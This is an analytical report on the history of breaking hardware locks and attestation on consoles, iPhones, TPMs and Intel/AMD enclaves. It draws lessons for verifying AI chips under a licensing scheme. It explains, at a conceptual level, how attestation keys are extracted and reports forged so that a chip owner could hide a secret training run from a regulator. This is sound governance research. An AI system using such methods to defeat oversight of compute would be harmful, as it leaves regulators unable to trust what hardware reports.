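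An update stopped Relapse, so it was not an attack on the boot ROM itself. The leaked keys may have helped researchers understand the system, but eleven months after the leak nobody had publicly used them to break it permanently. Sony was in much the same race as AACS LA had been with SlySoft. It had the advantage that it could require new firmware for online play, while owners who wanted to keep a jailbreak had to refuse updates.

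### The Switch 2 and a coding agent

News of the Switch 2's first public jailbreak broke on 22 October 2026. Sammy Hajhamid, a security researcher, had built it with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Hajhamid (2026), *jailbreaking the switch 2*, describes connecting Codex to an original Switch and a Switch 2 so that it could operate the controls and see the screen. He also bought a small motorised device to press the power button whenever the Switch 2 crashed.

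Hajhamid first had Codex try to get its own code to run on the Switch 2, and Codex targeted the console's browser software. It made some progress, but modern protections hindered it. Hajhamid then looked for an easier route and chose to attack software written for the original Switch, which the Switch 2 can also run. These programs lacked some of the newer protections, and he and Codex could read their code because hackers had already broken the first console's root of trust. By keeping old games working, Nintendo thus brought some of the old console's weaknesses into the new one.

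Codex found a flaw in SmileBASIC 4, a programming app, and worked on exploiting it. Hajhamid chose the app because hackers had used an earlier version to attack a previous Nintendo console, and he also picked a promising part of the operating system to attack next. He says the jailbreak took about two weeks of substantial effort. TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026) claims that Codex did most of the hard work, which may be fair, but Hajhamid supplied the strategy. Codex did write a modification of *Mario Kart World* largely by itself, in a day.

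The jailbreak let owners run homebrew, modify games and copy their saved files. It did not give them control of the start-up sequence, so they had to repeat the jailbreak with a computer every time they turned the console on, and they could not install permanent custom firmware. They also needed SmileBASIC 4, which disappeared from Nintendo's American and European shops almost immediately.

By 26 October other hackers had extended the method to copy complete games from the console. Nintendo closed the flaw in the operating system with version 23.5.0, released on 10 November, less than three weeks after the news broke. The modder OatmealDome explained that individual games still have flaws, but an attacker can no longer use them to get from the game into the rest of the system (Doolan 2026, *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*). Walker (2026), in *Nintendo Shuts Down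 Switch 2 Jailbreak, Sending Hackers Back To Square One*, thought the next successful attempt could be many years away, which seems optimistic given that one researcher and a coding agent needed two weeks for the first.

The boot ROM may last longer. In the discussion where mike_hearn summarized the Xbox One attack, a commenter called Retr0id said that the Switch 2 runs some of its start-up processors in pairs. Both processors in a pair run the same instructions, and the chip can stop if their results differ, so a glitch has to affect both in the same way.

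The update could not recover games that people had already copied. A new *Zelda* remake was running on PCs within hours of its release that month, and GamesRadar+'s *As Zelda* linked this to the jailbreak. OatmealDome expected hackers to still be able to copy some upcoming cartridge games, presumably because Nintendo had prepared them to run on the older firmware.

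## Smartphone boot locks and breaks that are kept secret

The dates in the console record come from people who announced their breaks, because hobbyists wanted credit and modchip sellers wanted customers. But someone who can break into an iPhone can often earn more by telling very few people.

A break is public once its discoverer has announced or released it, and private while only the discoverer and perhaps a few customers know of it. Sometimes the break is public but the method stays private, as when a researcher shows a hacked phone on stage without explaining how it was done. A record built from public breaks understates how often restrictions fail, because it omits private breaks that never become public and gives too late a date for many that are disclosed later. SlySoft's spare Blu-ray key, for instance, was private until the company needed it. If a device has no public break after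 five years, it may have held for that long, or someone may have been secretly breaking into it since the first year. The error is probably largest for the devices that are most valuable to break.

### How an iPhone checks its software

An iPhone runs only an operating system that Apple has signed. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes a chain of checks much like a console's. The boot ROM holds Apple's public key and uses it to check iBoot, the bootloader, which then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system. Phones with an A9 or older chip have an extra stage before iBoot. The boot ROM also has a recovery state, DFU mode, that lets a computer restore a damaged phone over USB.

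The Secure Enclave is a separate processor on the same chip as the main processor, with its own signed software and secure boot. It protects the keys to the owner's data and limits how often anyone can guess the passcode. An attacker who controls the main processor can therefore run any software on the phone but may still be unable to read most of the owner's data.

Jailbreaks differ in how long they last. A tethered jailbreak disappears when the phone restarts, and the owner needs a computer to apply it again. An untethered one survives a restart, which is harder to achieve because it has to get past the signature checks every time the phone starts. Many recent jailbreaks disappear on restart, but the owner can reapply them from an app on the phone.

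### From four weeks to 326 days

According to Steil's table, the original iPhone lasted eleven days before it was broken. Early jailbreaks often attacked the boot ROM, according to Trend Micro's *Permanent Jailbreak on iPhones Possible Using Checkm8 Unpatchable Exploit*. Later ones attacked the operating system, which Apple could repair, but they still came quickly for some years. Fortune (2015) reported a jailbreak of iOS 9 on 14 October 2015, four weeks after its release.

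iOS 26 lasted 326 days. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026), Lars Fröder released the jailbreak on 7 August 2026, and it covered only the first two releases of iOS 26, on devices with A12 or A13 chips. Apple had introduced those chips in 2018 and 2019. On newer phones, the release notes for *opa334/Dopamine 3.0* give iOS 17.3.1, from early 2024, as the limit, because the developers had no way past the Secure Page Table Monitor in later versions. This component, which Apple includes in A15 and later chips, controls access to memory without trusting the kernel, rather as the Xbox 360's hypervisor did.

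Better engineering explains much of the delay, but demand for jailbreaks also fell. Owners once jailbroke their phones to get features such as video recording before Apple offered them. Bada (2026), in *La renaissance du jailbreak*, asked who still needed a jailbreak now that European rules had partly opened the iPhone. iDownloadBlog's opinion piece *jailbreaking iPhones is officially a thing of the past* blamed Apple for making it hard to go back to older software, so that owners who lost a jailbreak to one faulty add-on often gave up. The 326 days are therefore the time it took someone to build a jailbreak and give it away when few people were still doing so.

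### checkm8

On 27 September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, an exploit for the boot ROM in Apple's A5 to A11 chips. CERT/CC, an American centre that catalogues software flaws, says the boot ROM contained a use-after-free error. The code kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, so an attacker could put something else there first. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) put the number of affected devices in the hundreds of millions, from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X, and called checkm8 the first public boot ROM exploit since 2010.

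Neither Apple nor attackers could alter the boot ROM, so Apple could not repair it. Attackers needed the phone in their hands and connected by cable, and checkm8 changed only what was in the phone's working memory. After a restart, the original code ran again and rejected unsigned software.

checkm8 also did not reveal data that the Secure Enclave guarded. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) advised owners to use a passcode with letters as well as digits, in addition to telling journalists and activists to buy a newer phone. The arithmetic shows why the passcode mattered. Apple designs its phones so that each guess takes about 80 milliseconds, even for someone who has removed the limit on the number of guesses. Trying all million six-digit codes would take about 22 hours. Six characters drawn from 26 letters and ten digits give 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, combinations, which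 would take more than five years.

Forensic firms soon packaged the exploit for police and other investigators, whom the lock keeps out of seized phones. In May 2021, Afonin (2021) described it as widely accepted among investigators in *Forensically Sound checkm8 Based Extraction of iPhone 5s, 6, 6s and SE*. His company released a version of its product in September 2022 that used the exploit on many of the 76 devices it covered (Afonin, 2022, *iOS Forensic Toolkit 8.0 Now Official*).

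### Waiting for people to buy new phones

Apple's customers could fully fix checkm8 only by buying a new phone. The A12 chip, which went on sale a year before axi0mX released the exploit, did not have the flaw, but at the time of the release Apple was still selling the iPhone 8, which did.

How long checkm8 stayed useful depends on what someone wanted it for. The iPhone X received its last major version of iOS in 2022, so a person who wanted a jailbroken phone with current software had about four years. The last vulnerable iPad stopped getting major versions in 2025, when Apple left it out of iPadOS 26 (iDownloadBlog, *iPadOS 26 drops support for iPad (7th generation)*). Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.10 and iPadOS 18.7.10* still lists fixes for that iPad in 2026, so Apple evidently thought people were using it. As a rough guide, if owners retired a fifth of the remaining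 vulnerable devices each year, about half would be in use after three years and a quarter after six. Checkm8 could stay useful much longer for a forensic examiner who has old phones to unlock.

Corellium's *iOS/iPadOS 26 and the “Trust, but Can’t Verify” Crisis* says that security testers relied on phones vulnerable to checkm8 for years because they needed full access to the system. Replacing vulnerable phones with newer models worked for Apple because most owners had no use for the flaw. A company that wanted unrestricted AI chips would keep the flawed ones for as long as they were worth the electricity to run.

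### usbliter8

A group called Paradigm Shift published another boot ROM exploit, usbliter8, on 18 June 2026. It works on the A12 and A13, the chips people had bought to escape checkm8. The Hacker News (2026) traces the fault to the USB controller, which could write incoming data to the wrong place in memory. A memory guard should have contained the error, but Apple's boot ROM left the guard in a mode that blocked nothing. The A11 is not affected because its software corrects the controller after every packet, and the A14 appears to set the guard properly.

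Apple thus removed one boot ROM flaw and exposed another in the same generation of chips. Every iPhone it introduced from the 4S in 2011 to the second SE in April 2020 now has a publicly known boot ROM exploit. Both exploits, like the one for the Switch, work through USB recovery.

The exploit's limits are much the same as checkm8's. An attacker needs the phone and a small circuit board, and VPNCentral's *Unpatchable usbliter8 Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* classes the exploit as tethered. It does not break the Secure Enclave, but its discoverers said in a statement quoted by 9to5Mac that it opens wider routes for attacking the enclave. Within a month, the forensic company Elcomsoft was adding the exploit to its software, according to its *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026).

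Each flaw had been in phones on sale for nearly eight years before anyone published it. Apple's newer chips lacked these flaws well before then, so Apple may have known about them, or it may have removed them by accident while rewriting the code. It isn't publicly known whether someone else had already found them and was using them. If so, the restriction failed much sooner than the publication dates suggest.

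### What silence is worth

Exploit brokers buy undisclosed flaws and sell them, mostly to governments. Their advertised prices have risen steeply. Zerodium offered $1 million for a remote, untethered iPhone jailbreak in 2015 and $2 million in 2019, and Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits in 2024. These are maximum offers, which brokers may advertise partly for publicity. They are also for attacks that work from a distance without the target's cooperation, whereas someone unlocking their own device can plug in a cable and press buttons. But the same flaws often serve both purposes, and a hobbyist who releases one for free forgoes a lot of money.

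Apple pays for flaws too, so that it can fix them. Its top bounty was $200,000 when the programme opened in 2016, $1 million from 2019 and $2 million from 2025, before bonuses. A broker's customers lose what they paid for as soon as Apple fixes the flaw, so they need the seller to keep it secret.

The best-known purchase involved an iPhone 5C that one of the attackers in the December 2015 San Bernardino shooting had used for work. The county, his employer, owned the phone and agreed to a search. The FBI asked a court to make Apple write software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode, then dropped the case in March 2016 because an outside firm had found a way in. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said that getting in had cost $900,000. A report listed by the podcast Security Conversations identified the firm as Azimuth, an Australian company. The 5C is in the range of phones that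 checkm8 opened to anyone for free three and a half years later.

Private tools do not always stay with the people who bought them. Azimuth became part of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. A reader's comment under Schneier (2026), *DarkSword Malware*, quotes a press report that Trenchant originally developed at least parts of Coruna, an iPhone attack kit that later turned up elsewhere. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, said it saw no signs that the kit was American. Hobbyists also seem to have built on DarkSword, an attack that somebody else had first used in secret, since Dopamine's release notes describe one of its new components as a cleaner alternative to DarkSword.

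An owner of AI chips who bought an exploit would have even more reason than a government to hide it. Governments use exploits on other people's phones, where the victim may notice, but the owner would use it only on hardware in its own building.

### Memory tags and the jailbreaks of late 2026

Apple's main recent answer to expensive exploits is Memory Integrity Enforcement, which it introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. The processor gives each block of memory a secret tag, and a program must present the matching tag to use the block. If a program writes past the end of its block into one with a different tag, the system stops it. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the block, so a program that still has the old tag can't use it. Changing the tag is meant to stop the kind of error that checkm8 exploited, but in the operating system and apps, where most attacks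 take place.

Apple says in *Memory Integrity Enforcement* that its own attack team worked on the design from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to rebuild real spyware attacks, including six that Apple charts step by step, and could not make any of them work. This is good evidence that old attacks would fail, but Apple chose the tests, and attackers will write new ones.

Calif, a security company, did so within eight months. CyberInsider reports that its researchers found two flaws in macOS, starting on 25 April 2026, and had a working attack by 1 May on a Mac whose M5 chip has the same protection. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model helped find and exploit the flaws, although Calif said getting past the new protection still took considerable human expertise. The attack started from an ordinary account on the machine, so it was only part of what a spyware maker would need.

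In October Calif showed an untethered jailbreak of the iPhone 18 Pro at a conference in Paris, again with help from AI models. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) called it the first of its kind on current Apple hardware since iOS 9. Later that month Calif jailbroke the new iPhone Duo within hours of its launch, according to GadgetBond's *iPhone Duo jailbroken just hours after release* (2026). Calif did not release a tool that owners could use, and AppleBülteni's *Calif, iPhone Duo’da iOS 27.1 jailbreak’ini satış günü gösterdi* (2026) said that iOS 27.2 would fix the flaws. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* confirmed that the jailbreak had bypassed the memory protection.

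Closing the flaws did not necessarily remove an attacker who had already used them. *Le jailbreak de Calif contourne le mode isolement d'iOS 27* (Martin, 2026) describes a November video in which Calif sent an iPhone 18 Pro a malicious PDF disguised as a CV, and the user accepted and opened it. The phone was in Lockdown Mode, which switches off many features to protect possible targets of spyware. Apple had said in March that it knew of no successful spyware attack on a phone in this mode. After the attack, the phone installed iOS 27.2 and restarted, but Calif's logo was still there. Calif did not say whether the attack would work on a phone that already had 27.2. A licensing scheme that forces AI chips to update would face the same problem, since an update installed by compromised software may leave the compromise in place.

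It is too early to say how much harder Apple's protection has made attacks. Calif's work shows that a skilled team can beat it. No public tool exists for these phones, which could be either because the work is difficult or because anyone who succeeds has better uses for the method than publishing it.

### Phones that owners may unlock

Some Android makers let owners switch off the boot lock. Google, for example, allows it on most Pixel phones bought directly from the company. The phone first erases the owner's data, so a thief cannot read the data by switching off the lock. Afterwards, it shows a warning each time it starts. Huawei used to give owners unlocking codes but stopped in 2018.

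A hobbyist whose Pixel can be unlocked has little need for an exploit, as with developer mode on the Xbox One. On a locked phone, the same person needs a flaw and has a reason to publish it. But unlocking doesn't help a forensic examiner, because it erases the data the examiner wants. Makers who allow unlocking can therefore expect fewer hobbyists to attack their phones, but about as much interest from the police and spyware companies.

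Forensic firms have attacked Android phones at the boot ROM too. *MediaTek Device Extraction With Boot ROM Interface Disabled*, a vendor's article on Forensic Focus, describes how access through the boot ROM of MediaTek's phone chips used to work regardless of the phone's brand or updates. Some phone makers then released a patch that blocked this access, but the vendor found another way to reach the boot ROM.

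## Proving what a computer runs: TPMs and the first Intel enclaves

A boot lock stops a phone or console from running software that its maker has not approved. Attestation lets the owner run anything, but a remote party, such as a game company, can refuse to deal with any machine whose signed statement about the software it is running is missing or wrong. The owner loses only what that party would have supplied, so attestation does not constrain an owner who needs nothing from anyone else.

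Many PCs use both secure boot, which blocks unsigned start-up software, and measured boot, which records what ran without blocking it. Wisehart (2026) points out in *Remote Attestation* that this record can expose a malicious driver that has a valid signature and would therefore pass secure boot.

### How a TPM records a start-up

The TPM keeps this record. It can be a separate chip on the motherboard or a program, called a firmware TPM, that runs in a protected part of the main processor. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, formed in 2003 to set the standard. Windows 11 requires a TPM.

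The record sits in a few registers that start at zero when the computer does. Software cannot write a value of its own choosing into them. It can only add a measurement, which is a hash of the next piece of software to run, and the TPM then calculates

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Suppose the firmware, bootloader and operating system have the measurements 12, 30 and 45. A toy hash could multiply the old value by 5, add the measurement and keep the remainder after dividing by 97.

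1. The firmware gives 5×0 + 12 = 12.
2. The bootloader gives 5×12 + 30 = 90.
3. The operating system gives 5×90 + 45 = 495, which leaves a remainder of 10.

If someone alters the bootloader so that its measurement is 31, the second value becomes 91, and the third becomes 500, which leaves 15. The altered bootloader is in control by the third step, so it could report a false measurement of the operating system. In the toy version, reporting 40 instead of 45 would bring the register back to 10. With a real hash, nobody can find the number that does this. The bootloader can't erase its own measurement either, because the earlier stage recorded that measurement before starting the bootloader, and the register returns to zero only when the TPM resets.

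To check a machine remotely, a server sends it a random number, and the TPM signs that number together with the register values to produce a "quote". The random number stops the machine's holder from reusing an old quote. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) explains that the signing key normally derives from an endorsement key that the manufacturer puts into each TPM, so the server can also confirm that the TPM is genuine.

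The server still needs a list of acceptable final values, and every update to the firmware or bootloader changes them. The security blog Unmitigated Risk argues that TPMs never had the effect their designers hoped for because nobody built a system for distributing the correct values for the huge variety of PCs in use. A regulator checking a few models of AI accelerator would have a much shorter list to maintain.

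A TPM can also seal a secret, which means encrypting it and releasing it only while the registers hold the expected values. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, seals its key this way, so a thief who starts a stolen laptop with different software does not get the key.

### What each kind of TPM failure exposed

Christopher Tarnovsky, the former satellite television pirate who had worked for NDS, showed in February 2010 that he could read the secrets inside a separate TPM chip made by Infineon. He dissolved the casing, got through a protective mesh of wires, and used a very fine needle to read unencrypted instructions inside the chip. The work took six months according to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*, and about nine according to Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*. LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference*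 reports that the microscope he used cost around $70,000.

An Infineon vice president told CBS News that the risk was manageable because "you are just attacking one computer". That is a fair answer if the chip only protects one laptop's disk, but it doesn't work for attestation, where an attacker can use one stolen key to vouch for other machines.

A much cheaper attack doesn't require opening the chip. When a separate TPM releases a disk key, the key travels to the processor over wires on the motherboard, where someone with inexpensive equipment can read it, much as Huang read the first Xbox's key. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) notes that Microsoft counters this by having the user enter a PIN as well. The signing key never crosses these wires, but a holder who wants to deceive a server may not need to extract it. Moghimi and colleagues mention attacks that tamper with the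 same connection to compromise the registers. If the holder can reset the TPM while the computer keeps running, the registers return to zero, and software can then feed in the measurements of a legitimate start-up, so that the TPM signs a false record with its genuine key.

A flaw in Infineon's software, reported in 2017, let attackers recover private keys without physical access to the device. An RSA private key depends on two large secret prime numbers, and Infineon's code chose primes with a particular structure, which made them much easier to work out from the public key. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) estimated that recovering a 1,024-bit key cost $40 to $80 and a 2,048-bit key $20,000 to $40,000. The flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012. It affected TPMs, smart cards and national identity cards, and every RSA key the faulty code had generated was weak.

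The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017 and gave it eight months before going public. An update fixed the code, but owners also had to replace the keys that the code had already produced. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) reported that Estonia decided to update 760,000 identity cards after other researchers announced a faster attack.

TPM-Fail, an attack published by Moghimi and colleagues in 2019, recovered signing keys by measuring how long TPMs took to sign. It used the same equation that exposed Sony's PlayStation 3 keys. The TPMs generated a new secret number *k* for each signature, as Sony had failed to do, but they finished slightly sooner when *k* began with several zeros, so an attacker with precise timing could pick out those signatures.

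A rough calculation shows why this was enough. One *k* in 16 begins with four zero bits, and a signature made with it reveals about four bits of information. The private key has 256 bits, so the attacker needs at least 64 such signatures, or about 1,000 signatures in total. On Intel's firmware TPM, the researchers needed about 1,300 and recovered the key in under two minutes. On a separate chip from STMicroelectronics, they needed fewer than 40,000 signatures. That chip had passed a certification that required resistance to timing attacks. Intel released a correction nine months after the researchers' report, and STMicroelectronics had a corrected chip for them to test within four months.

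Firmware TPMs have no exposed wires, but their security depends on the processor that runs them. AMD's runs on a small security processor with its own boot ROM. Jacob and colleagues disturbed this processor's voltage as it compared AMD's public key with the expected value, which made it accept their key instead. They could then extract a secret unique to that chip and use it to decrypt everything the TPM had stored. The equipment cost under $200, more than half of it for reusable test probes, and attacking a new machine took two to three hours. AMD could not fix the processors it had already sold. Intel had by then added circuits to its own security processor to detect voltage glitches of this kind.

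A short PIN gave little protection once an attacker had the TPM's contents. A working TPM limits guesses to one every ten minutes after repeated failures, so the researchers estimated that finding a typical four-digit PIN would take three and a half days. With the TPM's contents, an attacker can guess on a fast computer and find the same PIN in half a second. A 20-character password would still take about two years to find, because BitLocker mixes the password into the encryption. A Linux tool they examined did not do this, so it gave no protection once the TPM had failed.

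### Using TPMs against cheating

TPMs still protect well against malicious software and against thieves without specialist skills, which are most of the threats laptops face. Online games now use them to guard against the PC's owner, which is harder.

Activision's *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* came out on 14 November 2025 and requires a TPM and secure boot on PCs. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) describes how Microsoft's servers, rather than the player's PC, verify these settings. A check that runs only on the PC is weaker because a cheater can alter the program that performs it. *Battlefield 6* also requires a TPM and secure boot, according to TechRadar (2025).

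Linux is a more difficult case because owners can modify the core of the operating system and sign it with their own key, leaving secure boot on. In October 2026, Epic Games announced a system for Linux that uses measured boot to find out which keys the PC accepts, then sends the TPM's signed record to a server. Garrett (2026) explains this design in *Epic's EAC2 v2 seems fairly easily bypassable* and doubts that it will hold. Activision has also faced claims of a bypass. According to Techopedia, it responded that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw involved.

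Even an imperfect check can hurt the people who sell cheats. Epic Games' *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (2026) describes a billion-dollar market in subscriptions to tools that need very little skill. Few subscribers would open their PC and attach probes to the motherboard. A seller could extract one TPM's key and use it to sign for all of them, but a server could easily detect thousands of players with the same TPM.

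Microsoft is making this kind of check easier to adopt. Killian (2026), in *Windows 11's New Security Check Could Let Game Makers Block Your PC*, describes a feature that replaces many security checks with a single pass or fail. Apps such as Battle.net will be able to see the result. TechSpot (2026), in *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security*, expects a wide release no earlier than 2027.

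A forged report would be a more serious problem for a regulator looking for one secret training run than for a game company, which has other ways to catch cheats and suffers little damage from a few undetected ones.

### How SGX attestation works

A TPM's record covers everything a PC loads as it starts, which is a lot to check. SGX, which Intel introduced in 2015, limits the check to one program. The processor sets aside encrypted memory for the program, called an enclave, and blocks all other software from reading it, including the operating system. This memory was at first limited to 128 megabytes. As the enclave loads, the processor calculates a hash of its contents. The same program always gives the same hash, so a server can work out the right value in advance.

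An enclave can also seal data, or encrypt it for storage on an ordinary disk. The processor derives the sealing key from a secret in the chip and from the enclave's identity. An unrelated enclave, or the same one on another PC, gets a different key and can't read the data.

To attest, the processor needs its own private key. Intel kept this attestation key on the disk too, sealed so that only an Intel program called the quoting enclave could open it. *It Takes Two to #MeToo* (2018) describes how the quoting enclave signs a statement containing the other enclave's measurement, and how Intel's attestation service confirms that the signature came from a genuine processor.

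Intel designed SGX's original signatures to protect the owner's privacy. Each processor had a different private key, but the signature showed only that some processor in a large group had made it. In the most private mode, nobody could tell whether two signatures came from the same machine. A game company can notice one TPM signing for thousands of players, but this mode would hide that kind of reuse. *CacheOut* (2020) concludes that compromising one of these keys breaches the security of the whole SGX ecosystem, so SGX had some of the weakness of a system in which every processor holds the same secret.

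### From Foreshadow to Downfall

*A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) found that most attacks used side channels. Many exploited speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by working ahead before confirming that an instruction is allowed to use the data it requests. If it isn't allowed, the processor discards the result, but the work has already affected the cache, a small, fast memory. A program can detect the effect by timing its own use of the cache. An attacker who owns the machine can also use the operating system to pause an enclave just after it has loaded a secret.

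| Attack | Cause | Attestation keys |
|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, 2018 | Speculative reading of enclave data in the fastest cache | Exposed |
| Plundervolt, 2019 | Software could lower the processor's voltage until it made errors | Not exposed, though other keys were |
| SGAxe, 2020 | Speculative reading of data on its way out of the cache | Exposed on a fully updated machine |
| ÆPIC Leak, 2022 | The interrupt controller returned leftover data | Exposed |
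| Downfall, 2023 | Speculative reading of leftover data in an internal buffer | At risk, because the attack could read enclave data |

*SgxPectre Attacks* (2018), published some months before Foreshadow, also reported extracting attestation keys. SGX had therefore lasted about two and a half years before someone broke attestation, the part that remote parties relied on.

Attackers often got the attestation key by first recovering the sealing key, which let them decrypt the attestation key stored on disk. *ZombieLoad* (2019) recovered a full 128-bit sealing key. It also reports 100 trials on report keys, which enclaves get from the processor with the same instruction. In 30 per cent of those trials, the whole key was among the candidates, with an average of 8.8 bits of uncertainty left, or about 450 possibilities. *CacheOut*, the work behind SGAxe, had a noisier signal. It left about 4.5 candidates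 for each of the key's 16 bytes, or roughly 28 billion combinations (4.5¹⁶), which an ordinary computer can search.

Plundervolt was a form of glitching that required no soldering. Intel let software adjust the processor's voltage to save power, and an attacker could lower it just enough to cause errors in an enclave's calculations. defuse.ca's *Risk Analysis of Intel SGX and Other TEEs* says the researchers recovered two kinds of encryption key and created memory errors in programs that otherwise had none. They did not break attestation, but the analysis says a well-engineered version of the attack plausibly could have.

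ÆPIC Leak exploited the part of the processor that handles interrupts from other devices. That part returned old data when software read it, and some of the data belonged to enclaves. The attack did not rely on speculative execution or timing.

### How Intel restored trust

Intel could repair these flaws after sale because much of SGX depends on microcode, the replaceable low-level instructions inside a processor. Apple and Nintendo could not repair their boot ROMs after sale. Intel calls its repair process TCB recovery, after the "trusted computing base", which is everything that must work correctly for the system to be secure.

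Intel first writes new microcode, which PC makers distribute in firmware updates. The new microcode has a higher version number, which the processor uses to derive its keys. Older microcode cannot calculate the newer keys, so Intel can issue a new attestation key to a patched machine without exposing it to an attacker who stays on the old version. Intel's attestation service then reports signatures from unpatched machines as out of date.

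*SgxPectre Attacks* points out that someone who has extracted an old key can still imitate an enclave in ordinary software and produce a valid signature, though the service marks it as outdated. Each company that relies on the service has to decide whether to accept such signatures. CyberLink accepted them for the sake of customers who would not update, and lost its Blu-ray keys as a result. Re-keying also works only if the secrets fixed in the chip stay secret, and heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that a researcher has since read out a root key from an older Intel processor.

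The process is slow even when everyone cooperates. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* examined six major SGX flaws and found that PC makers took almost two months after publication to release updates. Some had an update ready before a flaw became public, while others took several months or never released one.

Every computer that helps run Secret Network, a blockchain meant to keep transactions private, holds the same master key in its enclave. A new computer receives the key once it passes attestation. Researchers told Intel about ÆPIC Leak on 5 December 2021 and published it on 9 August 2022, but Intel planned to keep trusting unpatched machines until March 2023, to give manufacturers time to update them. A vulnerable PC could therefore still pass attestation and receive the key after the attack code was public.

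The research team bought a cheap PC of this type, joined the network by following its ordinary instructions, and extracted the master key, which would have let them decrypt every private transaction since the network began. Secret Network stopped accepting new machines on 4 October, 56 days after publication and three days after the team confirmed the problem. Intel brought its deadline forward to 29 November, almost a year after it first learned of the flaw, and some popular servers and desktops were not due for updates until January.

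Anyone who had joined with a vulnerable PC before 4 October could still finish the attack later, because the sealed master key was already on their disk. The network's developers estimated that 4 per cent of registered machines were potentially vulnerable, but that figure excluded anyone who had deliberately avoided registering. Nobody can tell whether any of these owners took the key, and a new master key would protect only later transactions.

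### Does it matter that researchers got there first?

Defenders of enclaves can point out that academic researchers, not criminals, announced all five attacks in the table, and that Intel produced a fix for each. The researchers who exposed Secret Network advised developers to treat SGX as one layer of defence and plan for the next flaw, but did not recommend abandoning it. Demand has also continued. Consumer PCs no longer include SGX, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted computing hardware and similar methods now help to build nearly half the blocks on Ethereum, a major blockchain.

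This defence is fairly strong when the holder of the machine wants it to be secure. A large cloud company has a reputation to protect and will usually install updates promptly, so its customers are exposed for weeks or months, mostly to attackers who must first break into its systems.

It is much weaker when the processor's owner is the opponent. The owner can delay an update, extract the key while the flaw is open, and then use it to claim that machines ran the approved software when they never did. One key is enough until the verifier rejects it. The exposure may also have begun long before Downfall was published, since the flaw affected processors going back to 2015.

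For AI chips, a verifier could reduce the risk by refusing outdated signatures as soon as a fix is available and by giving every chip an identifiable key. Intel's later scheme for servers moved toward this by giving each processor a signed certificate, which lets Intel revoke one without affecting the rest. Even so, in 2025 researchers forged attestations from newer server enclaves with about $1,000 of equipment. Identifiable keys would at least let an inspector notice one chip reporting from two places, or reporting far more work than it could do. To avoid detection, a careful owner would use each stolen key only to lie about the chip it came from, and would therefore have to extract a key from every chip whose work they wanted to hide.

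## Physical attacks on server enclaves and Nvidia's confidential computing

In 2025, researchers forged attestations from server enclaves, but they had to open the server first. Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to stop anyone who could do so. Whether this is a good answer depends on the product's threat model and on whether buyers use the product in ways the model covers. The threat model defines which attackers the product should withstand and what they can do.

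Most current server enclaves protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents on a shared server. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's design treats the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, as hostile and assumes it may try to read any memory, pause a virtual machine or control its devices. But the design also assumes that whoever houses the server will not attack the hardware while it is running. In most clouds the same company runs the hypervisor and houses the server, so the customer has to trust that company not to attack the hardware, even though the design treats its software as hostile.

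This line is hard to draw in practice. Asad and colleagues count technicians who can reach a switched-off server as untrusted, yet someone would normally fit an interposer, a small circuit between the processor and its memory, while the server is off.

### Why server enclaves gave up two protections

Intel's PC enclaves covered at most 512 megabytes of memory, while its server enclaves cover up to a terabyte. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness of the server versions to this increase. On PCs, the processor encrypted data using a value that changed with every write, and it checked that memory returned the latest version of the data. Intel dropped both protections on servers.

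Keeping them would have meant storing a counter for every block of memory. With 64-byte blocks, 512 megabytes has about 8 million blocks and a terabyte has about 17 billion. That many counters do not fit inside a processor, so they would have to sit in ordinary memory, where they would also need protection. The processor would then have to do extra work on every read to check them.

The encryption on servers is deterministic, meaning the result depends only on the key, the address and the data. In a simplified example, suppose the processor encrypts a number by adding the secret key, 37, times the address and keeping the last two digits. At address 2 it adds 74. If a program writes 5, then 9, then 5 again, the memory receives 79, 83 and 79. Someone watching the wires can see that the first and third values are equal without knowing the key. At address 3 the same 5 becomes 16, so repeated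 values are visible only within one address. Adding 1 to the first write, 2 to the second and 3 to the third would hide the repeat, because the memory would then receive 80, 85 and 82.

In the toy version, anyone who knew one of the values could work out the key. AES, the real cipher, prevents this, but the repetition is just as visible.

Repetition in encrypted data can be enough to expose a signing key. To make an ECDSA signature, the kind Sony used on the PlayStation 3, a program needs a secret number *k*. It typically processes *k* a few bits at a time and looks up a table entry for each piece. With four-bit pieces, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 lookups. An observer who has learned what each encrypted entry looks like can recognise which one the program uses each time, and so work out *k* piece by piece. Anyone who knows *k* can calculate the private key from a single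 signature, whereas exploiting Sony's mistake took two.

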